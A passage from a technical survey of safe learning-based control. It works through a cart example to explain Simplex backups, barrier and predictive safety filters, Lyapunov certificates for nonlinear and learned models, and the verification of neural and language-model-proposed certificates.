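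Because the cart's cost includes u², the faster rate is possible only if we already know enough about the system for data collected under optimal feedback to identify the rest. According to earlier work, knowing B exactly would be enough.

The fallback protects the average cost, but it doesn't keep the cart on the track. The threshold for |x|² grows with log T and comes from the regret proof, so it may allow positions far beyond the limit. The algorithm also checks the state only after the cart has moved. K_0 has to stabilise the true system, so the engineer needs a certified controller before learning begins.

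Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh include limits on the state and input in the learning problem in *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control of the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2026). Earlier work with several state variables achieved regret of order T^(2/3) and enforced the limits for every disturbance in a bounded set. Hutchinson and colleagues achieve order √T, apart from logarithmic factors, but require each limit to hold only with a chosen probability at each step, which allows Gaussian noise.

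The algorithm chooses a target covariance for the state and input because, with Gaussian noise, the covariance determines the probability of breaking a limit. It first finds the covariance with the lowest cost that the model's uncertainty allows. This choice is optimistic and may be unsafe, so the algorithm mixes it with the covariance of a policy known to be safe until the mixture passes a pessimistic check. It then moves gradually toward the new target, because an abrupt change of policy could break a limit on the way.

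The known policy must be stable and satisfy the limits with some margin. Leaving the cart's motor off would not qualify, but the engineer could use K = [-0.25, -1] as the base controller and let the algorithm learn an additional force.

The probability applies to each step separately. With a 5% allowance, a run of 1,000 steps could exceed a limit 50 times on average and still satisfy the guarantee.

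## Checking each action while the system runs

The cart's certificate covers only the controller u = Kx. An engineer may prefer to run something faster or more capable that nobody can certify, such as a neural network trained by trial and error. The certificate still helps because it identifies a set of states from which u = Kx can keep the cart on the track. The untrusted controller may apply any force that is sure to keep the cart in this set. If a proposed force might take the cart out of the set, the certified controller takes over.

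### The one-step test

Suppose the untrusted controller proposes the input u at state x. The learned model predicts the next state A-hat x + B-hat u. The true next state differs from it by D_A x + D_B u + w, which has length at most eps_A|x| + eps_B|u| + w-bar. Multiplying this length by sqrt(λ_max) bounds its P-norm, so the test accepts u if

P-norm of (A-hat x + B-hat u) + sqrt(λ_max)(eps_A|x| + eps_B|u| + w-bar) ≤ c.

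Here c is the P-norm at the edge of the backup's invariant set, which is 1.272 for the cart.

Induction shows that a cart that starts in the safe set never leaves it. Suppose the state is in the set at step k. If u passes the test, the next state is in the set for every allowed error and disturbance. If u fails, the backup acts. Even from the edge of the set, where the P-norm is 1.272, the backup brings the P-norm to at most 0.957 × 1.272 + 0.025 = 1.242, so the next state is still in the set.

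The proof assumes nothing about how the untrusted controller chooses its action, so it holds even if the controller's training failed, its software has bugs, or it changes during operation. At least one action always passes the test, because the backup's own action passes everywhere in the set.

At x = (0.5, 0), where the cart is at rest halfway to the limit, all forces from -0.79 to 0.20 pass the test. A force of 0.20 gives a total of 1.267. A force of 0.21 gives 1.285 and fails, though it would pass without the margin, at 1.224. The backup would apply -0.125, for a total of 0.789.

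Motor limits shrink the set because the motor must be able to deliver the force the backup commands. Within the cart's set, the backup can command a force of up to 0.72. If the motor can deliver only 0.5, the level set has to shrink to c = 0.884, which just excludes the cart at rest at position 0.5. If the motor limit were below about 0.33, c would fall below 0.575, the smallest level that can be certified as invariant with this P, and there would be no certificate.

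The test also requires an accurate measurement of the state. If the measurement can be off by 0.005, the total needs a further margin of 0.020, and the force of 0.20 no longer passes.

### The Simplex architecture

A Simplex architecture combines an untrusted main controller with a certified backup. Crenshaw (2008) credits it to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues (2017), in *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance*, describe a standard way to design the backup and its set together. A convex optimisation takes a linear model and linear limits on the state and the actuators. It returns a gain K, which defines the backup, and a matrix P, which defines the set x'Px < 1 where the limits hold. Engineers have used this method for systems as complicated as the automated landing manoeuvres of an F-16.

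In the simplest version, the backup takes over when the state comes close to the edge of the ellipsoid. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to set this margin, which is to multiply the state's fastest possible rate of change by the length of a time step. This works when the steps are short, but the cart's steps are too long. Even with forces limited to 0.2, the state can change by a P-norm of 1.85 in one step, which exceeds the whole set's 1.272. Predicting the next state from the proposed action avoids this problem, and *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses this one-step prediction to decide when to switch.

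The engineer also has to decide when the backup should hand control back. Suppose the main controller is faulty and always proposes a force of 0.2, and it regains control as soon as its proposal passes the check. On the learned model, the cart soon alternates between the states (0.5, -0.1) and (0.4, 0.1), and the force switches between 0.2 and -0.2 at every step. The cart is safe, but this rapid switching, called chattering, wears out the motor.

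A lower threshold for handing back control reduces the chattering. In this example, if the backup runs until the P-norm falls to 0.6, it runs for three steps at a time. The threshold must be above 0.575, because the certificate doesn't guarantee that the P-norm will fall any lower. Even with a threshold of 0.6, the state is only guaranteed to return from the edge of the set within 76 steps, compared with 26 for a threshold of 0.8.

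*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* instead keeps the backup in control for a minimum time, called a dwell time. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) requires each backup to return the state to the main controller's region by a deadline without leaving the safe region. The method designs backups for several sampling periods, and a monitor switches between them to save computing resources.

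A late check can be as dangerous as a wrong one. Suppose the test accepts a force of 0.20 at (0.5, 0), the next check does not finish in time, and the motor repeats the last command. The learned model predicts that the repeated command leads to the state (0.7, 0.4), and that the next position will then be 1.1 whatever force the motor applies.

Abdi and colleagues prevent this by running the backup first in every cycle, so that its command is ready for the actuator. The untrusted controller runs next. The decision module runs last and replaces the backup's command only if the untrusted controller's command passes its check. If the decision module fails to run, the backup's command stays in place. If the backup itself does not finish on time, a hardware timer restarts the whole computer, which must restart fast enough for the backup to run again before its safety deadline. Abdi and colleagues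 assume that a fault can stop the backup or the decision module but cannot make either produce a wrong output, and that sensor readings stay correct.

None of these switching rules helps if the machine has changed so much that the error bounds are false. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) adds a monitor that estimates the uncertainty and can trigger the switch even while the state is well inside the set. Its backup tolerates some physical faults as well as software faults. *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) describes a related design, L1-Simplex, whose adaptive backup estimates the model's error and compensates for it.

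### Filters that correct the action

A safety filter can replace a rejected action with the closest action that passes, instead of switching fully to the backup. If the policy outputs 0.5 at (0.5, 0), the filter applies 0.20, whereas a Simplex switch would apply -0.125.

Many filters use a control barrier function, a function h that is nonnegative exactly on the safe set. Vats, Xia and Figueroa (2026), in *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies*, give the usual condition in continuous time, dh/dt ≥ -αh. It allows h to fall, but more and more slowly as the state approaches the edge. For a system that moves in steps, the corresponding condition is

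h(x+) ≥ (1 - γ)h(x), with γ between 0 and 1.

For the cart, let h be 1.272 minus the P-norm. With γ = 1, the condition is the same as the one-step test. With γ = 0.5, the state may cover at most half of the remaining distance to the edge in one step, so the largest force accepted at (0.5, 0) falls from 0.20 to 0.09. The backup's action satisfies the condition for any γ from 0.02 to 1, even with the margin for model error. The engineer can therefore choose γ to suit the machine. Smaller values make the filter act earlier.

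A filter can also require the Lyapunov function V to fall at every step, so that the cart returns toward the centre. This is much stricter. At (0.5, 0), the motor would have to push toward the centre with a force of at least 0.04, so it could not be off. Because a disturbance can raise V near the centre, the filter has to drop the requirement inside a small level set.

Some functions that describe the limit don't work as barriers. With h = 1 - x1, for example, no force satisfies the condition when the cart from the earlier example is at position 0.9 with velocity 0.5. A barrier taken from an invariant set excludes this state in advance. Yang, Islam and colleagues use barrier certificates to find invariant sets for Simplex designs on hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden changes of mode.

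Requirements can also conflict. Vats and colleagues add a slack variable to the Lyapunov condition but not to the barrier condition, so if no correction satisfies both, the filter gives up progress toward the target to keep the robot away from the obstacle.

Filters can also introduce unwanted resting points. If the faulty policy always pushes the cart outward with a force of 0.2, the filter brings it to rest at about 0.68 with almost no force. This is better than chattering, but the cart stays there as long as the policy keeps pushing. Vats and colleagues describe a similar problem in which a robot heading straight for an obstacle stops in front of it and never reaches its target.

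*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) raises further objections to barrier filters. Near the edge of the safe set, small changes in the state can repeatedly switch the correction on and off. The optimisation is convex when the input enters the dynamics linearly, but otherwise it may be nonconvex and hard to finish within a fixed time. The paper also describes constructing a valid barrier function for a nonlinear system with limited inputs as an open problem.

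### Simulating the backup

The ellipse test rejects many actions from which the backup could recover, because the backup can keep the cart on the track from states far outside the ellipse. Abdi and colleagues describe a less restrictive check, sometimes called shielding. It computes which states the system could reach if the untrusted controller acts for one interval and the backup acts from then on, and it allows the action if none of those states violates a limit.

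For the cart, the check follows the predicted path and surrounds it with a tube that covers the model error and the disturbances. After a force of 0.42 at (0.5, 0), the position is at most 0.998 two steps later and at most 0.935 three steps later. By the fourth step, the P-norm is at most 1.15, so the whole tube is inside the certified ellipse and the simulation can stop. The check therefore accepts more than twice the force that the one-step test allows.

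The guarantee still follows by induction, because if the next proposal fails, the backup takes over from a state that the previous simulation already covered. The state no longer has to be in the ellipse at every step, as long as the backup can bring it there without violating a limit.

Vats and colleagues show how to choose the simulation's length in advance when the simulated controller is exponentially stable. If its Lyapunov function V_L satisfies dV_L/dt ≤ -αV_L and lies between c_1|x|² and c_2|x|², the state is within a distance η of the target after at most

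(2/α) ln(sqrt(c_2/c_1) |x_0| / η).

If everything within η of the target is safe, the simulation can end there. For the cart after the force of 0.42, the stepwise version of this formula would require 13 backup steps, even with an exact model. If the simulation instead checks at each step whether the tube has entered the ellipse, it needs only three backup steps.

The new barrier function is the smallest value of h along the simulated path. The path avoids every obstacle if and only if this value is nonnegative. A filter based on this function doesn't act merely because the robot passes close to an obstacle, as long as the simulated path stays clear.

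Vats and colleagues prove that no larger set is invariant under the simulated motion, and conclude that their certificate is the least conservative one. Their conclusion holds only for that motion policy, since a different controller might recover from states outside the set. The proof also assumes that the robot follows the model exactly, so it leaves no margin for the errors that the cart's tube covers.

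### Planning a recovery

A fixed backup may apply less force than the machine can. If the cart's backup used the gentle gain K = [-0.04, -0.4], a cart at position 0.5 with velocity 0.3 would drift to 1.024, and the simulation would reject that state. But a force of -0.3 would stop the cart at 0.8.

Predictive safety filters search for such recoveries by optimising a short plan at every step. The optimisation keeps the plan's first input as close as possible to the proposed action, while requiring the tube around the plan to stay within the limits and end inside the backup's invariant set. Ending in that set guarantees that the plan can continue safely beyond its last step.

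If the proposed action allows no valid plan, the filter chooses the closest input that allows one. If the solver fails or runs late, the controller can apply the next input from the previous plan, with the tube's feedback correction, and switch to the backup when that plan ends. The previous plan remains valid for every error and disturbance within the bounds, so a missed deadline doesn't cause a violation. But the filter needs a valid plan before the untrusted controller starts.

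The table compares the checks for the cart at rest at 0.5.

| Check | Computation per step | Largest accepted force | Allowance for model error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step ellipse test | One prediction | 0.20 | One margin |
| Barrier filter, γ = 0.5 | A small convex problem | 0.09 | One margin |
| Simulated backup | Several predictions | 0.42 | Growing tube |
| Predictive filter | Optimisation over a whole plan | At least 0.42 | Growing tube |

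For this state, planning can add little to the simulated backup. The cart's position two steps ahead depends on the proposed force but not on later forces. Any proposed force above 0.5 would take that position past 1, even if the model were exact. Planning would help more if the backup were weak or the motor were limited.

Simulating the backup takes little computation for the cart because the model is linear and has only two states. For nonlinear systems, Jäger and colleagues note that simple shapes such as boxes or ellipsoids cannot closely fit the curved sets of reachable states. The overestimate accumulates at every step, and more precise shapes may take too long to compute during operation.

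### A Simplex controller on a delivery robot

Jäger and colleagues move most of this computation to the design stage. They built a Simplex controller for a two-wheeled delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its path. The state consists of the robot's sideways distance from the path and its heading error.

They first find an ellipsoid in which the backup is stable, then divide the surrounding states into small cells. A cell counts as safe if every simulated path from it stays within 1 m and enters the ellipsoid. They repeat this for different ranges of path curvature, which takes about 100 minutes per backup on a laptop. During operation, the controller estimates the range of curvature ahead and accepts a predicted state only if it is safe for every curvature in that range.

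The guarantee may not hold if the curvature moves from one range to another during a recovery, because each simulation assumes that it stays within one range. A state may be safe under each of two ranges separately, but the backup's motion under the first can lead to a state that is unsafe under the second. Similarly, a loop that alternates between two stable matrices can be unstable.

The robot has two backups, one with a larger safe region and one that drives faster. The controller can start a recovery with the first and switch to the second once that is safe. The researchers tested the system by injecting faults, for instance reversing the main controller's steering in simulation. When the simulated robot matched the design model exactly, a one-step prediction kept it within 0.982 m of the path in every run (1,000 for each of four setups).

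Results on the real robot were very different. The experiments covered each backup alone and both together on circles of three curvatures, for a total of nine setups at each prediction length. The system predicts the state that would result from applying the proposed command for that length of time, then checks that state.

| Prediction length | Largest deviation | Setups with a violation |
|---|---|---|
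| 1 step (0.05 s) | 11.44 m | 9 of 9 |
| 5 steps (0.25 s) | 2.31 m | 9 of 9 |
| 10 steps (0.5 s) | 1.11 m | 2 of 9 |
| 15 steps (0.75 s) | 0.68 m | 0 of 9 |

The design model leaves out wheel slip, actuator delay and limits on acceleration. A longer prediction makes the backup take over earlier, which leaves room for these effects. No proof connects 15 steps to a bound on the model's error, so the evidence for that length is experimental and comes from 70 interventions at these speeds and curvatures. Jäger and colleagues propose including the missing effects in the design model instead of tuning the prediction length.

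Over 81,749 cycles, the check took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, well within the 50 ms control period. However, the worst measured time is not a proven limit, and Jäger and colleagues call for a formal timing analysis.

In a final test, the main controller was a neural network that imitated a human driver. With a 12-step prediction, the robot stayed within 0.41 m of its path in three runs on an urban test track. The backup intervened about once per run, for at most 1.05 s.

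### A learned Lyapunov function for robot arms

The Lyapunov function can also come from a neural network. *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems* (Cirrincione and Fagiolini, 2026) uses such a function to filter the torques of simulated robot arms. A standard adaptive controller provides the basic torque, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning adds a correction. The Lyapunov function has the form V(x) = x'P(x)x, where a network computes P(x) in a way that keeps it positive definite.

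For an arm, the rate of change of V is a + b'τ, where τ is the torque and a and b depend on the state. The filter requires this rate to be at most -αV. Writing s = -a - αV, it applies

τ - (max(0, b'τ - s) / |b|²) b.

This is the smallest correction that satisfies the requirement, and computing it requires no optimisation solver. Where b is zero, the torque has no effect on V, so the filter can work only if V is already falling fast enough. Everywhere else a suitable torque exists, but the proof does not bound its size.

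The correction can therefore become very large when b is small. If b'τ exceeds s by 0.01 and |b| is 0.001, the filter changes the torque by 10 newton metres. Cirrincione and Fagiolini attribute a failure in their experiments to these large corrections. With no payload and normal friction, the arm's root-mean-square tracking error was 22.1 radians with the filter and 0.5 radians with the adaptive controller alone. Turning the filter off when b was very small reduced the problem but did not remove it.

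Subtracting L_V δ from s allows for model error. Here L_V bounds the gradient of V, and δ bounds the difference between the learned and true dynamics. The true arm is then stable as long as the state stays in the region where both bounds hold.

But these conditions depend on estimates. Cirrincione and Fagiolini estimate L_V at about 600 and note that it may grow early in training. δ must be at least as large as the worst error anywhere in the region, but training measures only an average error. Cirrincione and Fagiolini also have no proof that the arm stays in the region.

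In the tests that separated the components, the version with the best tracking left out the robust margin, so the robust stability theorem does not cover it. With a payload of 0.4 kg and normal friction, this version reduced the tracking error by 41%, from 0.417 to 0.247 radians. Adding a margin of 0.5 raised the error to 0.443, which is worse than the adaptive controller alone. If L_V is 600, even this margin covers a model error of only 0.0008.

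The gain is also limited to a narrow range of payloads. In the main payload sweep, the method did worse than the adaptive controller at every payload from 0.8 to 1.5 kg. At 0.2 kg with high friction, the text reports an improvement of 32%, but the error in the results table is more than twice the baseline.

Cirrincione and Fagiolini also give a theorem for extending the decrease condition from sampled states to the whole region. As the number of samples grows, the theorem's bound on the largest violation approaches the average violation. The bound can't be correct in general, because a function can violate the condition severely in a small area and still have a small average violation.

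## Extending the check to nonlinear models

The cart's certificate assumes that the true system is linear. Real machines are only approximately linear, because a track's slope can change along its length and a motor can lose torque at high speed. The linear tests still work near an equilibrium, and a bound on the nonlinearity determines how far from the equilibrium they remain valid.

### Linearising and bounding the remainder

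Suppose the true closed loop is x+ = f(x), with an equilibrium at the origin. Linearising it means writing

f(x) = Jx + g(x),

where J is the matrix of partial derivatives of f at the origin and g is the remainder. If the second derivatives of f have size at most m within some ball around the origin, Taylor's theorem gives |g(x)| ≤ (m/2)|x|² in that ball.

For the cart, J = M + E, with E of size at most 0.0406 as before. Suppose the remainder is at most 0.05|x|², and leave out the disturbance for now. The total push on the learned loop is then at most (0.0406 + 0.05|x|)|x|, so the remainder acts like extra model error that grows with distance. The basic Lyapunov test limits the push at each state separately, so V falls wherever

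0.0406 + 0.05|x| < 0.0840,

which means |x| < 0.867.

This ball is not invariant, so the engineer needs a level set that fits inside it. A state of P-norm c has length at most c/sqrt(λ_min), so the largest level set that fits contains the states with P-norm up to 0.867 × sqrt(1.080) = 0.901. Every motion that starts in this set returns to the centre for any E and g within the bounds. The set includes the states where the cart is at rest up to 0.51 from the centre.

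### Why the certified region is too small

The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the system returns to its equilibrium, and a certified level set is usually only a small part of it. Suppose the learned model is exact except for an extra force of 0.05 x1² on the cart. The cart then has a second equilibrium at position 5. If it starts at rest at position 4, it still returns to the centre, but the certificate covers resting positions only up to 0.51.

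Some of this gap is unavoidable because the certificate has to cover every permitted system. In one of them, the worst E and the worst remainder together create an equilibrium at position 2.67 and velocity -0.34. The P-norm there is 4.29, so no larger level set of this P could be correct.

The rest comes from the analysis, because 0.901 was calculated as if the state where the loop contracts least were also the longest state in the level set. But contraction is weakest in the direction where P is largest, and a state of P-norm c in that direction has length only 0.401c. Accounting for this is enough to prove, with the same P, that V falls at every state with P-norm up to 2.16. The track's limit then reduces the safe level to 1.272, the same as for the linear cart.

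With w-bar at 0.01, this P narrowly fails, because it can certify a level set only for disturbances up to 0.0094. The optimised ellipse from the state bound still works, and it can be scaled up to the track's limit, where it includes carts at rest up to 0.78 from the centre.

Even the best ellipse will miss part of most regions of attraction, because their boundaries are usually not elliptical and V may have to rise for a while along a motion that eventually returns to the equilibrium.

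### Sum-of-squares search

If f is a polynomial, a computer can search for a polynomial Lyapunov function V of higher degree. Each condition on V requires some polynomial to be nonnegative, which is hard to test. Sum-of-squares methods test the stronger condition that the polynomial is a sum of squares of other polynomials. A polynomial meets this condition exactly when it equals z'Gz, where z lists the monomials up to half its degree and G is a positive semidefinite matrix. Finding G is an LMI problem.

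To require a decrease only within a distance δ of the origin, the engineer adds a polynomial multiplier, as in the S-procedure. In continuous time, the condition is that

-dV/dt - q(x)(δ² - |x|²)

is a sum of squares for some q that is itself a sum of squares. Inside the ball the bracket is nonnegative, so V cannot rise there. For the single-state system dx/dt = -x + x³ with V = x², choosing q = 2x² leaves 2x²(1 - δ²), which is a sum of squares whenever δ is at most 1. The true region of attraction is |x| < 1, so in this case the method loses nothing.

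Some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares, so a failed search is inconclusive. The problem also grows quickly. With 10 states, polynomials of degree 4 require 66 entries in z and about 2,200 separate entries in G. Polynomials of degree 6 require 286 and about 41,000.

### Higher-order Taylor models

Hoyos, Lu and Mou (2026), in *Stability Transfer for Autonomous Systems via Higher-Order Taylor-Truncated Lyapunov Certificates*, extend this to systems that are not polynomial. They replace f by its Taylor polynomial f_p of order p and bound the remainder by k|x|^(p+1), where k is a bound on the derivatives of order p + 1, divided by (p + 1)!. Suppose V falls along the polynomial model at a rate of at least

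μ |∇V| |x|^c, with c < p + 1.

The remainder can change this rate by at most |∇V| k|x|^(p+1), so V also decreases along the true system's trajectories wherever |x| is below (μ/k)^(1/(p+1-c)), as long as the bounds hold out to that radius.

For dx/dt = -x + x³, a first-order model gives a radius of only 0.58. Its remainder bound uses the second derivative, 6x, whose magnitude grows with distance from the origin. A second-order model gives the true radius of 1 because its remainder bound uses the third derivative, which is constant.

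Hoyos and colleagues test their method on a pendulum with nonlinear damping. They solve the sum-of-squares problem for a quadratic V at each of 30 fixed values of δ, taking about 0.15 seconds per value. The best radius is 0.697 for a first-order model, 1.020 for a third-order model and 1.23 for a fifth-order model. Motions that start in the ball may leave it, so the certified region is again a level set inside the ball. The pendulum's other equilibria are at an angle of π, so even the fifth-order region stops well short of them.

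They also use the method to choose a controller. For a system with an unstable equilibrium, they try 25 LQR designs and keep the lowest-gain design that still certifies a given starting state. Its gain is 16.5% smaller than that of the most aggressive design. The margin is very thin, however, because V is 29.132 at the starting state and the certified level is 29.139.

### Bilinear systems as uncertain linear ones

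The cart becomes bilinear if its motor's strength changes with position, for example by 10% per unit:

x2+ = x2 + (1 + 0.1 x1)u.

Inside the track, the motor delivers between 90% and 110% of the commanded force. An engineer can ignore how the motor's strength depends on x1 and treat the strength as an unknown number in that range. The earlier corner test then applies, and the P from Q = I passes it at both 90% and 110%. The level set with P-norm 1.272 is therefore invariant if the rest of the model is exact. A remainder bound of 0.103|x|² on the product, used in the simple way that gave 0.901, would certify only 0.846.

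In *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity*, Sattar, Jedra and colleagues (2026) develop this idea into a design method. They choose an ellipsoid of states in advance, treat the state in the bilinear term as an unknown from that ellipsoid, and bound the learned model's error by a quadratic function of the state and input. Solving an LMI then gives a controller and a certified region inside the ellipsoid. The result is conservative because the LMI also covers changes in the unknown that no real motion could produce.

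A sum-of-squares design keeps the bilinear term exact and is practical for about 10 to 15 states at the lowest degree. Sattar and colleagues describe it as allowing Lyapunov functions of any degree, but the convex program they give still uses a quadratic one.

The two designs also need different amounts of data. In a two-state example, the LMI design needed 33 samples from each of two experiments for the region |x|² ≤ 0.1, and 3,999 for |x|² ≤ 0.9. The sum-of-squares design needed 1,040 and gave a controller that stabilises the system from every state. That guarantee holds only where the error bound does, and the bound from data covers a limited range of inputs. Both designs took less than 0.02 seconds. Neither allows for disturbances during operation.

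### Growing the region as data arrive

All of these methods start with equations of known form. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017), Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues instead learn the unknown part of the dynamics with a Gaussian process. They start from a controller that is stable in a small region and enlarge that region without letting the system leave it.

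The model predicts the next state as μ(x, u), with an error of at most βσ(x, u). With probability at least 1 - δ, this bound holds at all states and inputs and after every measurement. If the Lyapunov function v has Lipschitz constant L_v, its value at the next state is at most

v(μ(x, u)) + L_v βσ(x, u).

Berkenkamp and colleagues can't check infinitely many states, so they check that v falls at the points of a grid in which every state is within a distance τ of some grid point. Moving from a grid point to a state within τ of it changes v(x) by at most L_v τ and changes v at the next state by at most L_v L_f (1 + L_π)τ, where L_v, L_f and L_π are Lipschitz constants for v, the dynamics and the controller. If v is guaranteed to fall by more than the sum of these two bounds at every grid point in a level set, it falls at every state in that set, and the set is part of the region of attraction.

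The condition must fail very close to the origin, because v(x) is smaller there than the required decrease and v cannot become negative. The grid check can therefore prove a decrease only outside a small neighbourhood of the origin. Inside that neighbourhood, the engineer needs another argument, such as linearisation with a remainder bound.

The grid also has to be very fine. For the linear cart without disturbances, suppose the engineer uses the P-norm as v and checks the region where the P-norm is between 0.1 and 1.272. A uniform grid would need about 2 million points. If the spacing could grow with distance from the origin, about 62,000 would be enough. Two such carts together have four state variables, and a uniform grid for them would need several trillion points. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest an adaptive grid for larger systems.

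Their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Improve the controller by gradient descent, with a penalty where v might not fall.
2. Find the largest level set in which every grid point passes.
3. Find the pairs of state and input from which the next state is sure to stay in that set.
4. Drive the system to the pair where the model is most uncertain, measure the result and update the model.

Each measurement also reduces the uncertainty at nearby states, including some just outside the level set. When those states pass the check, the set grows. If a new controller has a smaller certified region, the engineer can go back to the previous one.

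Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that an idealised version of their algorithm keeps the system inside the true region of attraction with probability at least 1 - δ. After finitely many measurements, it also certifies at least as large a region as a method that already knows v at the next state to a chosen accuracy. The proof requires a known bound on the complexity of the unknown dynamics, measured by a norm that depends on the kernel, and assumes that the system can reach any state the algorithm selects for measurement. The practical algorithm lacks the guarantee on how far the region grows.

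The test of the practical algorithm used a simulated inverted pendulum whose limited torque could not bring it back upright beyond a certain angle. The prior model was linear, with too low a mass and no friction. The controller was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons each. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown and still lay inside the true one, and the pendulum never fell during learning.

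This experiment does not have the full guarantee. The theoretical β was too cautious for efficient learning, so Berkenkamp and colleagues set it to 2. This makes the decrease probable at each state separately, but not at every state at once. If each check had a 5% chance of being wrong, a grid of thousands of points could easily contain an error.

### Planning where the model is accurate

Another approach is to keep the machine in places where its model is accurate. Knuth, Chou and colleagues, in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, bound the model's error throughout a region by

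ε = Lb + e.

Here e is the largest error at the training points, b is the greatest distance from any point in the region to the nearest training point, and L is a Lipschitz constant for the error itself. The earlier Lipschitz bound added the constants of the model and the true system, but L can be far smaller than that sum if the two functions rise and fall together. In the one-dimensional illustration, L is 0.19, b is 0.36 and e is 0.12, so ε is 0.19.

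The trusted region is a union of balls of radius r around training points. The planner keeps each planned state and input at least ε inside this region, so that the model's error cannot take the real system out of it. If L is below 1 and r exceeds e/(1 - L), the planner can confirm this margin quickly by finding one training point within r - ε of the planned state and input.

The planner must also show that feedback can cancel each deviation in one step. Tracking errors then do not accumulate, so the plan can be as long as necessary. To cancel deviations this way, the learned model needs at least as many inputs as state variables. A robot arm controlled through its joint velocities qualifies, but the cart, with one input and two state variables, does not.

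L depends on the true system, so Knuth and colleagues estimate it statistically. They record the steepest slope in each of many batches of samples, fit a distribution with a finite upper limit to those values, and take a cautious estimate of that limit. Their method needs three such constants. If each estimate is high enough with probability ρ, they give the overall probability as ρ³, which assumes the estimates are independent. The theory behind the fit is exact only for infinitely large batches, and the samples may miss a narrow region where the slope is steep. The method also cannot handle random disturbances, because two different outcomes from the same state and input would make the slope infinite.

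### Models built to be stable

Some learning methods force the model itself to be stable. *Data-Driven Control with Inherent Lyapunov Stability* (Min, Richards and Azizan, 2023) trains three neural networks together to learn a model, a controller and a Lyapunov function V. If the model's predicted motion under the controller does not reduce V at a rate of at least αV, the method changes the prediction by the smallest amount that achieves this rate. Cirrincione and Fagiolini's torque filter uses the same formula, but here the correction changes only the model and not the machine.

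The model is therefore stable even before training, when its weights are random. So its stability alone says nothing about the real machine. Min and colleagues' second theorem gives a further condition:

(L_f + L_f*)δ + e < α ε_pd r² / M_r.

L_f and L_f* are Lipschitz constants for the true system and the model, and e is the largest error at the data points. δ is the greatest distance from any state and its control input to the nearest data point, so the left side bounds the model's error everywhere in the region. On the right, V is at least ε_pd|x|² by construction, and M_r is the largest gradient of V outside a ball of radius r. If the condition holds, V decreases along the true system's trajectories everywhere outside the ball, so the state eventually enters the ball, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it stays there.

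This condition can require a lot of data. For example, a system might have two state variables with |x| at most 1, V = 0.5|x|², α = 1 and Lipschitz constants that add up to 4. For the state to reach a ball of radius 0.1, the condition then requires δ below 0.00125, even if the model fits every data point exactly. That takes about a million points, all placed exactly where the controller operates. Min and colleagues' experiments used 100,000 points, spread at random over states and inputs. The theorem also assumes that the real state never leaves the region covered by the data.

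The proof also does not cover states near the origin, because it assumes the exact correction. To avoid dividing by very small numbers, the practical version limits the correction where the gradient of V is small. With the paper's settings and V close to 0.5|x|², this affects every state within about 0.03 of the origin.

A model built to be stable can have several equilibria. Betteti, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2026), in *Safe-by-Design Learning via Energy-based Neural Networks*, learn an energy function with several valleys, along with terms for friction and inputs. Only the inputs can raise the model's energy. A level set of the energy around the bottom of a valley is invariant as long as the input is too weak to overcome friction anywhere on the set's boundary. Their examples include a 12-dimensional model of a small drone.

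This is useful only if the friction acts in every direction. For a mass on a spring with friction coefficient b, the permitted force at speed |v| is b|v|, which drops to zero as the mass turns around, so no input can be certified using the physical energy. As with Min and colleagues' method, the basic guarantee covers only the learned model. If the engineer can bound the mismatch between the model and the real system, the guarantee can be extended to the real system, but this reduces the permitted input, possibly to zero.

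### Neural Lyapunov functions and their verification

A neural network can also represent a Lyapunov function V for a system whose equations are fixed. Training penalises the network at each sampled state where V fails to fall, so the trained network usually meets the condition at nearly all the samples. This does not prove that V falls between the samples. If V fails to fall on one ten-thousandth of the region, 10,000 random samples have a 37% chance of missing all of those states, which may be where the machine gets stuck.

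A satisfiability (SMT) solver can prove that V falls throughout the region by showing that no state there has V(f(x)) ≥ V(x). If it finds such a state, the engineer adds this counterexample to the training data and trains again. To cover model error, the solver can treat the push e as another unknown and search for a state and a permitted push that together keep V from falling. This doubles the number of variables.

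Some solvers may also report that a slightly weakened version of the search has a solution. This result neither proves nor refutes the original condition, but some tools accept the certificate anyway.

Bound propagation computes the range of values that V can take over a box of states by passing bounds through the network layer by layer. Its simplest form ignores how quantities depend on one another. For example, if x+ = 0.5x and V = |x|, then for states between a and b it shows only that V is at least a now and at most 0.5b at the next step. It can prove a decrease only if b is less than 2a, so it has to divide the region into small boxes, and no finite number of them reaches the origin. Linear bound propagation keeps bounds that are linear functions of x. In this example it gives the change as exactly -0.5x, so one box is enough.

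The difficulty near the origin is common. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that many published methods leave out a neighbourhood of the origin or replace functions such as the sine with Taylor approximations. Cao and colleagues ran five existing methods on the systems each could handle, with up to 40 minutes per system. The methods verified 19 of 51 systems by their own standards, but only 11 of these certificates passed when Cao and colleagues restored the original conditions.

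One of the five, FOSSIL 2.0, trains neural certificates and checks them with an SMT solver. It verified 8 of 49 systems, and 5 of those certificates met the strict conditions. A method based on linear bound propagation verified 4 of 8 systems, and all 4 certificates met the strict conditions. A third method represents V with a polynomial network and checks it with sums of squares. It verified 7 of 8 systems, but only 3 of those certificates met the strict conditions.

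### Certificates proposed by a language model

In Cao and colleagues' own method, a language model writes a certificate as a formula, together with a controller if the system needs one. After a quick test on sampled states, each condition is checked by an SMT solver or by Lean, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if a small trusted program can verify every step. For Lean, the language model also writes the proof and revises it using error messages. If a condition fails or remains unproved, the model proposes another certificate. The guarantee does not depend on trusting the language model, because the model cannot change the conditions or the checkers.

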